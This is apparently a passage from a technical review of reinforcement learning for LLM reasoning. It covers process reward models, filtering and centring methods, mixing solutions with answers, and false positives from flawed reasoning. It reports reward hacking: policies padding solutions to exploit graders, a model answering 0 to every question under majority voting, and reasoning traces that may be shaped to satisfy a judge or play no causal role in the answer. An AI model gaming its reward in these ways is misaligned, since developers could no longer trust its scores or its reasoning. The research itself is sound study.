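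In reinforcement learning, a grader that does well on fixed solutions can still give misleading step scores. One reason is that a wrong attempt can look good at every step. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to maximise an expression in four positive variables. The model assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The attempt's inequalities looked plausible and its algebra was orderly, so the process reward model gave it 0.736. If the training program adds this score to the reward, the model receives substantial credit for a wrong solution.

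The other reason is that the policy drifts during training. It begins to write solutions unlike those the process reward model learned from, so the grader's scores become less reliable. Training also pushes the policy toward solutions that the grader overrates, because they receive more reward than they would if graded correctly.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added the average step score to the answer reward. The policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of steps that the grader scored highly. Its outputs became much less varied, and it was less accurate than with the answer reward alone. The damage was greatest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 23.6% to 15.7%. The grader came from the Qwen family, so it may have been less reliable at grading a Llama model's writing.

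DeepSeek had already left process reward models out of R1's training. Guo and colleagues gave three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels don't scale. And the policy can learn to exploit a trained grader, while retraining the grader to keep up takes compute and complicates training. They still considered such graders useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search. Lightman and colleagues' results, which came from ranking finished solutions, are consistent with this. TIPS makes labels much easier to obtain, which weakens the second objection but doesn't address the other two.

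### Filtering attempts and centring scores

Ye and colleagues' own method, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), uses the step scores to decide which attempts to train on and then leaves the reward to the answer check. For each question:

1. The policy writes more attempts than the update needs, for example 16 when it needs 8.
2. The process reward model scores every step, and the program averages the scores for each attempt. It subtracts a penalty if an attempt has only one step or too many.
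3. The program separates the correct attempts from the wrong ones and keeps as equal a number of each as it can.
4. Among the correct attempts, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages.

If 10 of the 16 attempts are correct, PROF discards the 6 correct ones with the lowest step scores and 2 of the 6 wrong ones. The remaining attempts receive the usual GRPO advantages. High step scores can therefore keep a correct attempt in the update, but they can't increase its reward, and a wrong attempt gets no credit for fluent steps. Padding could still help a correct attempt pass the filter, so the penalty for too many steps matters.

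The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer reward only | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Answer reward plus step scores | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF, random choice of wrong attempts | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| PROF, lowest-scoring wrong attempts | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

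PROF avoids the collapse and improves on GRPO by 0.7 to 3 points in five of the six cases. With Llama, ranking the wrong attempts too gave slightly worse results than GRPO. The filter still works fairly well with a weaker grader. When Ye and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter process reward model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the Qwen 7B policy still reached 50.5% or 51.0%, depending on the version.

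PROF improves the reasoning itself less than the headline suggests. Ye and colleagues asked a Claude model to check correct solutions from the untrained Qwen 7B model, and it found flaws in 26% of them. The filter removed 66% of the flawed solutions, but it dropped half of all correct solutions, so a random filter would have removed about 50%. Filtering reduced the flawed share of correct solutions from 26% to about 18%. After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of GRPO's correct test solutions and 6% of PROF's. Some of PROF's accuracy advantage over GRPO may also come from sampling more attempts, although an advantage remained at equal estimated compute.

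Rezaei Ravari and colleagues keep the step scores in the update but remove the general bonus for wrong attempts. Their method, PROGRS, calculates the average score of the wrong attempts at each question and subtracts it from each of their scores. The attempt at the maximisation problem scored 0.736 and the average for the wrong attempts was 0.643, so its bonus shrinks to 0.093. If $S_i$ is the step score of attempt $i$ and $\bar{S}_{\text{wrong}}$ the average over wrong attempts, the final advantage is

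$$A_i = A_i^{\text{answer}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the step scores. The bonuses for wrong attempts now add up to zero. As a group they gain nothing, but the better-scored ones still do better than the rest. PROGRS also lowers the score of an attempt whose step scores jump up and down within groups of three neighbouring steps.

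With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500 using eight attempts per question. Training on answers alone reached 68.4% with eight attempts and 69.7% with 16. Without centring the step scores, PROGRS's accuracy fell to 67.8%, slightly below answer-only training with eight attempts. Without the penalty for unstable scores, it fell to 71.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS beat one of the answer-only runs on MATH-500, by 81.5% to 77.3%, but lost to it on AMC 2023, by 57.0% to 66.0%. The efficiency comparisons include the number of attempts but not all the compute used to run the process reward model.

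Centring also means that when every attempt at a question fails, PROGRS still reinforces the wrong attempts with above-average scores, whereas under GRPO the model learns nothing. This is useful if those attempts are closer to a solution, but if they are merely more fluent, it trains the model in the wrong direction and the answer check does nothing to correct it.

Neither PROGRS nor PROF is clearly better. On the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, PROGRS has higher reported accuracy than PROF on four of five benchmarks but lower accuracy on MinervaMath (22.4% against 30.0%). The two methods used different training problems and settings, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues call the comparison only indicative.

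### Proofs without a final answer

Filtering and centring both rely on an answer check, which isn't available for proofs. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek therefore returned to graded reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Their grader reads a proof, writes an analysis of its faults and gives one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Because it scores the whole proof rather than each step, it isn't strictly a process reward model.

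Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the grader to match human experts' scores. This reward has the same loophole as the one in TIPS, because a grader can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing faults. They trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults exist and included its judgement in the first grader's reward.

The developers then trained the proof-writing model on the first grader's scores. The model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for admitting a fault than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct. The developers kept updating the grader to deal with drift. As the proofs became harder to judge, they ran many separate analyses of each one and combined the results into a new training label. These labels eventually replaced human labelling.

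The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students, when it could generate and check many proofs for each problem. These scores show that training on graded reasoning can produce strong results, but they are partly due to the extra computation at test time.

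## Combining a few full solutions with many bare answers

Developers can collect full solutions for a small share of the problems and only answers for the rest, instead of supervising part of every solution. They then usually train the model in two stages, with a short round of SFT on the solutions followed by a longer round of RLVR on the answers. DeepSeek trained one model without the SFT stage and one with it.

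### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its DeepSeek-V3 base model, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). R1-Zero learned from no worked solutions except any in its pretraining text.

DeepSeek built R1 to write more readable traces. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) divides its training into four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of long reasoning traces.
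2. RLVR on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the share of the trace's words that are in the target language.
3. SFT on about 600,000 of the model's own correct reasoning samples and about 200,000 samples of other kinds.
4. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning.

The first traces therefore influenced a much larger set that the model wrote itself. But comparing the two models is a poor test of what those traces contributed, because R1's training also included a language reward and second rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

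### How many solutions, and who writes them

Pang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on their company-reports task, in which the model decides whether two figures refer to the same fact. Every run started from Qwen3-8B. F1 combines precision and recall in finding the true matches, and both scores are averages over annual reports and share prospectuses.

| Training | Written solutions | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
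|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0 | 79.8 | 52.2 |
| SFT on solutions | 10,000 | 79.2 | 57.6 |
| RLVR | 0 | 88.1 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with solutions as hints | 10,000 | 89.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 10,000 | 90.3 | 78.4 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 1,000 | 89.8 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 1,000, a quarter of them wrong | 90.0 | 77.7 |

The first 1,000 full solutions add 2.9 points of F1 to RLVR, and the next 9,000 add only 1.2. Pang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 put errors into a quarter of the human solutions while keeping each solution's general procedure, and this didn't lower the final score.

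The number of full solutions mattered much more before RLVR. Straight after SFT, the model's F1 on annual reports was 59.4 with 10,000 solutions and 49.1 with 1,000. RLVR then reduced the gap to 0.9 points. Pang and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the procedure (find each figure, work out what it measures, match the names and dates, compare) and that RLVR can teach the rest from bare answers.

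If the procedure is what matters, a person may not need to write the solutions. Pang and colleagues gave a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a description of the procedure and two human-written examples, then asked it to solve the training problems. They withheld the answers so it couldn't work backwards from them. F1 on annual reports was 83.6 with 1,000 generated solutions, compared with 82.3 with 1,000 human solutions and 83.2 with 10,000. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, generated solutions scored 87.9 and human ones 87.2. Copying the large model's raw reasoning worked less well, scoring 79.4 on annual reports and 85.6 on bank transactions.

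People therefore write only one procedure and two examples per task, though they still have to label tens of thousands of answers. The saving depends on a single procedure fitting every case. Pang and colleagues exclude varied mathematics problems and competitive programming, where each problem may need its own approach. Their scores measure only the answers, so they don't show that a model trained on faulty solutions reasons soundly.

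### Why a few solutions can go a long way

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of how rewarding correct answers can amplify rare solutions. The task is a form of parity in which the answer is the product of a list of 1s and −1s. A share $p$ of the training examples show all the running products before the answer, and the rest show only the answer.

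With 50 numbers and $p = 0.25$, a transformer trained to predict the next token did no better than chance when always choosing the most likely token, even after about 13 million examples. GRPO with a reward only for the answer then raised its accuracy to 100% within a small number of updates.

The model had learned the running products long before. It had also learned how often they appear, so when sampling, it wrote a full trace a quarter of the time and got the answer right. The rest of the time it guessed, and half the guesses were right. Sampled accuracy was therefore $p + (1-p)/2$, or 62.5%.

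Choosing the most likely token at each step hides this ability. A full trace always begins with the first number in the list, and half of the guesses happen to begin with the same token. After writing it, the model must either continue or stop. When $p = 0.25$, full traces make up 0.25 of all outputs and guesses with that first token make up 0.375, so the model stops. It continues only when $p > (1-p)/2$, which means $p > 1/3$. The transformers changed behaviour at about this threshold.

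Reward changes the proportions. Suppose training keeps only the correct outputs and imitates them, as STaR does. Every full trace survives but only half the guesses do, so the new share of full traces is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Each round doubles the odds, $p/(1-p)$. One round takes $p$ from 0.25 to 0.40, which is past the threshold. Passing the threshold takes six rounds from $p = 0.01$ and nine from $p = 0.001$.

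Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors trained by gradient descent. The number of rounds grows with $\log((1-p)/p)$, and the total number of updates is polynomial in the length of the list if full traces aren't exponentially rare. The theorem assumes a reward that checks the whole trace. In the transformer experiments, GRPO also worked when the reward checked only the answer, but STaR was unstable with that reward at high sampling temperatures.

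A few traces therefore help much more here than the linear exchange rate for mixed datasets suggests. But the odds of a full trace double each round only if guesses fail half the time. If a shortcut gave the right answer 90% of the time, the odds would rise by only 11% per round. A guess at the product of two five-digit numbers, by contrast, is almost never right, so nearly every rewarded output contains the full working.

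The model must also be able to write correct traces before reinforcement learning can reward them. When the researchers started GRPO too early in the parity experiment, the outputs could grow longer without becoming correct. In the hardest multiplication test, with seven-digit numbers and working shown in 10% of examples, the model never learned to produce the working, and reinforcement learning couldn't make up for that.

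Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model, after removing the reasoning from 95% of the training examples. With SFT, accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on all the reasoning. GRPO quickly closed the gap, even when it started after a single pass of SFT. Accuracy then kept rising, and the model's solutions stopped resembling those in the training data. The researchers think this later gain came from pretraining, so amplifying rare examples explains only part of the improvement.

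### When the answers are few, wrong or missing

The two-stage recipe assumes a large supply of reliable answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested what happens without one. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, under three kinds of weak supervision:

- **Scarce data:** as few as eight problems.
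- **Noisy reward:** a share of the stored answers replaced by the model's own most common wrong answer.
- **Self-generated reward:** no stored answers, with a reward either for agreeing with the majority of 16 attempts or for the model's confidence in its own text.

When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on eight mathematics problems, its training reward rose for about 300 updates and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. A run with 2,048 problems was no better at that point. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 updates and gained 10.8 points. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models also kept improving when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong, while Llama's results deteriorated at 50%. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it memorised whatever answers it received.

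Majority voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose five of eight attempts at the pen problem leave out the discount and get 72, while the other three get the correct answer, 54. The vote rewards the wrong attempts, so under GRPO each of them gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one gets −1.29, which makes 72 more common in later attempts. Among the models in the study, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved with the majority-vote reward. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then learned to answer 0 to everything. In one trace it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, gave 0 as its final answer, and received the full reward. The confidence reward eventually caused performance to collapse in every setting.

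Rahman and colleagues think the difference comes from how faithful a model's reasoning is before reinforcement learning. They call a trace faithful if it supports the model's answer, right or wrong, and they used OpenAI's o3 to judge faithfulness. On mathematics, Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, but its correct answers had faithful traces much less often.

The claim that faithfulness predicts generalisation rests on a few models, with eight prompts and 16 attempts per prompt at each checkpoint. It is also weaker outside mathematics. On science questions, nearly all traces were faithful for every model, and on graph puzzles, Qwen and Llama had similar rates of faithful traces. However, the variety among faithful traces did identify the model that generalised best in each subject.

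### Adding reasoning traces to Llama

To test the explanation, Rahman and colleagues tried to repair Llama before reinforcement learning. They pretrained one copy of the 3.2 3B base model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then ran SFT on 43,500 problems, with either long reasoning traces or only the final write-ups as targets. The table summarises their training curves on mathematics. In the noisy setting, 70% of the answers were wrong.

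| Preparation before RLVR | Eight problems | Noisy answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's standard instruction-tuned model | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Write-ups only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, then write-ups | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Extra pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

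The long traces improved results in two settings, and the extra pretraining greatly increased their effect. The traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful, but they changed its length and style too, so the experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause. The two SFT datasets also differed in size, with roughly 1 billion tokens of traces and 0.27 billion of write-ups. Rahman and colleagues call this difference negligible beside 52 billion tokens of pretraining, but that argument doesn't apply to the copy without extra pretraining.

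In the sample that the paper prints, the write-up still sets out its steps. What it lacks is the exploratory reasoning that comes before them, so the result is about that material more than about worked solutions in general. And 43,500 checked traces is a large collection. The intervention lets a model manage with poor answers later by supplying far more reasoning first. (Whether SFT also makes the answer depend more on the trace is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

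### Using both signals in one stage

The two-stage recipe stops using the full solutions once RLVR begins. Training on the sum of the SFT and RLVR objectives keeps the solutions in use, but the two updates can conflict. Suppose the model reliably solves the pen problem by first discounting the price of each pen. RLVR makes that first step more probable, while SFT on a reference solution that takes the discount off the total makes it less probable.

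Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, designed a method called BRIDGE to reduce this conflict. It adds a small set of parameters $w$, known as a low-rank adapter, to the model's main parameters $\theta$, and the model writes text using both. Each training step has three updates:

1. Update $\theta$ with a weighted sum of the SFT and RLVR gradients.
2. Update a separate copy of the main parameters, $\hat\theta$, with the RLVR gradient alone.
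3. Update $w$ to increase

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta, w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta, w)\big]$$

$J_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-probability of the reference solutions, $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected reward, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how much more reward the jointly trained model gets than the copy trained without solutions. The first two updates form an inner loop that trains the model, and the third is an outer loop that makes the solutions more useful for that training. The outer loop does this by changing $w$, not by accepting or rejecting individual solutions. The new $w$ changes the model on which the next SFT gradient is calculated, and therefore how the same text updates $\theta$.

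The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. CHORD, another single-stage method, adjusts the weight of each objective during training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| RLVR | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| Fixed sum of SFT and RLVR | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
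| LUFFY | 32.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| CHORD | 32.5 | 20.8 | 45.9 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

The fixed sum was worse than RLVR alone on all three models, and the two-stage recipe beat RLVR on only one. BRIDGE beat the best alternative by 2.8 to 4 points, but much of that lead comes from two small contests, with 30 and 40 problems and one greedy attempt per problem. On the three larger benchmarks, its average lead over the same alternative was 1.3 to 2.1 points. The outer loop seems to matter, since Qwen3-8B fell to 40.3% without it, about the same as with the fixed sum.

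BRIDGE also took less time than the two-stage recipe, 6.9 hours against 12.3 for the smaller Qwen model, because starting with SFT made the two-stage recipe's rollouts very long. It also works better than RLVR when the answer check is faulty. When Chen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random, BRIDGE scored 32.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and RLVR scored 13.9%. The flipped rewards don't affect the part of BRIDGE's training signal that comes from the solutions. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the two-stage recipe performed under this noise.

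All 8,500 or so training problems came with a trace from DeepSeek-R1, so these experiments don't test whether BRIDGE would work if only a small share of the problems had one.

### Deciding which votes to trust

At the other end of the range, most problems have neither a solution nor an answer. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a small set of problems with known answers to decide when a majority vote is safe to train on. Simply mixing problems with and without known answers made little difference. With 1,000 known answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 problems scored by majority vote gave 39.2%, and the best of the other self-generated rewards gave 40.0%.

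TRAPO compares how the model's performance changes on the two sets:

1. For each problem with a known answer, record the share of correct rollouts in every pass through the data. For each of the others, record the share that agrees with the majority.
2. At first, update the model only on problems with known answers.
3. Compare each unlabelled problem's record with the average record of the trusted set, using cosine similarity. This measures whether two series of numbers have the same shape, whatever their overall level.
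4. Train on the unlabelled problems with the most similar records, and add those records to the trusted set.

Suppose the average on the known problems rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. A problem with agreement rates of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 has a similarity score of almost 1. One that stays at 0.9 scores 0.95, and one that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 scores 0.81. Growing agreement on a wrong answer would also score high. The first phase gives some protection because the model isn't yet training on its own votes and so can't strengthen a wrong consensus that way, but this protection ends once the votes begin to supply rewards.

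Yang and colleagues found that unlabelled problems with high similarity scores, meaning that their records resembled the trusted average, had much higher true accuracy. The table compares average accuracy in percent on mathematics and on three tests from other fields.

| Training data | Method | Mathematics | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 without answers | Majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
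| 1,000 with answers | RLVR | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 with answers, 3,000 without | TRAPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 with answers | RLVR | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 with answers, 12,000 without | TRAPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 with answers | RLVR | 45.5 | 57.3 |

TRAPO matched full RLVR on mathematics with under a tenth of the answers, and beat it by 2.4 points outside mathematics. It scored lower than full RLVR on the 2024 AIME and the AMC and tied on Minerva, so the abstract is wrong to claim that it won on every benchmark. Most of the improvement came from the first 4,000 answers. The 12,000 unlabelled problems added 2.5 points on mathematics, about as much as another 41,000 answers would have.

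TRAPO's advantage over voting alone was clearest on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's performance collapsed within tens of updates when it was trained without any answers, but improved steadily with TRAPO, much as it did with ordinary RLVR.

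## Correct answers from flawed reasoning

The pen trace wrongly puts 25% of 72 at 20 but still reaches the correct answer, so an answer check gives it the same reward as a sound trace. RLVR could therefore raise a model's accuracy while reinforcing bad reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much this happens, partly because they judge reasoning differently.

### Counting false positives

Human review is the most direct method, but reviewers need a rule for small faults. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, asked annotators to look for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but let them ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, count such slips as false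 positives. For example, if a problem asks for the absolute value of $x$ and a model finds $x = -5$ instead of $x = 5$, the solution is a false positive even though the final answer is correct. Reviewers can also disagree even when they apply the same rule, as the raters in the GSM8K study by Uesato and colleagues often did.

Model graders are cheaper, but their quality varies a lot. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at detecting false positives. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in tests by Mang and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.90 against human judgements. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a 72-billion-parameter process reward model caught most flawed solutions but also rejected many sound ones, often over trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

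Formal proof systems such as Lean check every inference, so a flawed proof can't pass. But someone first has to translate the problem and its solution into a formal language, which is hard to do for ordinary mathematical text. Large-scale counts of correct answers with flawed reasoning therefore rely on models to grade the reasoning.

Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check solutions with correct answers from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. Ye and colleagues used a Claude model and found a rate within that range, 26%.

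Stronger models also produce false positives. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from their own 4-billion-parameter model had come from flawed reasoning, then tested four leading 2025 models on them. They report false positives in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the questions were already known to allow correct answers from flawed reasoning, these aren't general error rates.

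### The argument that reward favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the optimistic case in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound trace leads to the right answer and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. Their main assumption, the Logic Prior, is that $\alpha > \beta$. This applies the task-advantage ratio to whole traces instead of single steps.

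If a share $s$ of the traces is sound, the average reward is $s\alpha + (1-s)\beta$. Subtracting this from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the expected GRPO advantages for large groups:

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

The first is positive and the second is negative, so on average the update makes sound traces more likely.

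For the three pen traces from the latent-variable calculation, the expected advantage is +1.18 for the sound trace and −0.30 on average for the two unsound ones, as the theorem predicts. But the unsound trace that puts the discount at 20 succeeds more often than the model's average, so its expected advantage is +0.34 and the update still reinforces it.

The proof applies to any feature of a reasoning trace that correlates with correct answers, not only soundness. GRPO reinforces such a feature whether or not it improves the reasoning. An earlier version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), applies the same argument to long and short traces to explain why R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer.

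Wen and colleagues name several exceptions. A base model may have biases or false beliefs from pretraining that happen to produce right answers, and RLVR would then strengthen them. They suspect this explains R1-Zero's poor readability and mixed languages. The theorem also covers only the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee that sound reasoning carries over to new ones. It also requires rewards to vary within a group, so it no longer applies once every rollout in the group is right.

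### Pass@K with the reasoning checked

The paper's experiments respond to a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after RLVR on pass@K. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $K$, grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably. Wen and colleagues object that a base model given hundreds of attempts can get a short answer right by luck.

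Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also judged correct. For $G$ attempts at a question, of which $D$ have both a right answer and sound reasoning, it is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts at the pen problem reach 54, one of them through the faulty trace. A random choice of four attempts includes a right answer with probability 0.79 but a sound solution with probability only 0.50. (Palandye and colleagues use the name CoT-Pass@1 for something else, the share of single attempts with a right final answer.)

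Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model that other researchers had trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. On one geometry question, the base model assumed without justification that a rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, but still got the right answer, 480.

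The advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics questions. RLVR also gave no clear advantage in mathematics at large $K$ when the model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. On programming problems, where running the code makes lucky guesses rare, a similar model did improve on ordinary pass@K.

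The judge is the weakest part of this evidence. If a single check wrongly passes 20% of flawed traces and the checks are independent, a flawed trace passes all three 0.8% of the time and at least one 49% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore report results under three rules, requiring a trace to pass at least one check, a majority, or all three, and they inspected difficult cases by hand. But one model runs all three checks, so it may miss the same errors each time. Its instructions also treat missing steps as errors, which may lower the score of a base model that writes short solutions. They acknowledge that RLVR may instead have taught the model to write traces in which this judge finds no errors.

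### Whether the flawed share falls during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and checked the rollouts along the way. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first 20 steps (16 gradient updates each). After about 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but on a typical one of these questions, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Because all the rollouts in such groups earned the same reward, further training could not fix the flawed reasoning in the other 30%. The 2025 version reports that accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning on questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts.

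Ding and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems. The share of its correct answers that relied on flawed reasoning stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose. The two runs used different base models and judges, and nobody has repeated either run with the other's judge.

A model can reason well more often even if the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stays the same. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while that share stays at 30%. CoT-Pass@1, the share of all attempts with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, then doubles from 28% to 56%, as Wen and colleagues would expect. But false positives, which are rewarded despite their flawed reasoning, also double, from 12% to 24% of attempts.

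*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), a study of GSM8K, supports a weaker version of the optimistic claim. Language models checking for errors between neighbouring steps found fewer after RLVR, especially on problems the trained model had newly learned to solve. However, steps can follow from one another and still be false, as in the pen trace that starts from 38 pens.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

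A trace may also be sound but play no part in how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure this with two scores in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the trace off early and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ trace tokens. Then

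$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is just as likely to answer 54 after one word of the pen trace as after all of it, CIR is close to zero.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. A program removes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o mini then tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if its two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The trace "find the total, then take off the discount" would probably score 0, because a reader who hasn't seen the question has no numbers to work with.

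Neither score measures whether the reasoning is correct, since a model can rely heavily on a false step and GPT-4o mini can give the same wrong answer twice. CIR also penalises a model for checking its work. If the model reaches 54 halfway through its trace and then verifies it, the second half adds almost nothing to the sum but still counts towards $T$.

Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and calculations. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Accuracy gains correlated with SR gains (rank correlation 0.57) but not clearly with CIR gains (0.17). On a geometry task, the traces began to include concrete equations and intermediate results. On a matrix task, they shrank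 to vague plans while accuracy improved.

To find out whether the traces helped the models answer correctly, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer without writing traces. The models that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than the second set on tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one score ended higher.

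### A few expert traces, or a reward for using them

A further experiment suggests that reasoning can be useful even on the tasks with low scores. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with scores near zero and ran SFT on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before RLVR. The training text included the reasoning but not the final answer.

| Expert traces | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
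| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without the traces and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces. So useful reasoning existed for these tasks, but RLVR alone hadn't produced it.

SFT doesn't always have this lasting effect. In the chess experiments by Kim and colleagues, answer-only training after SFT made the model's chosen move agree with its own analysis much less often. This may be because a chess model can learn to pick good moves without its written analysis, whereas a small model may be unable to do a long series of matrix operations without writing them out.

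The other remedy needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added either SR or CIR to the answer reward with equal weight. Each reward generally improved the other score as well, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its trace, so they also used a stricter version that removes restatements of the question, and the gains remained. But on tasks that the base model almost never solved, the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy.

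### Comparing the two positions

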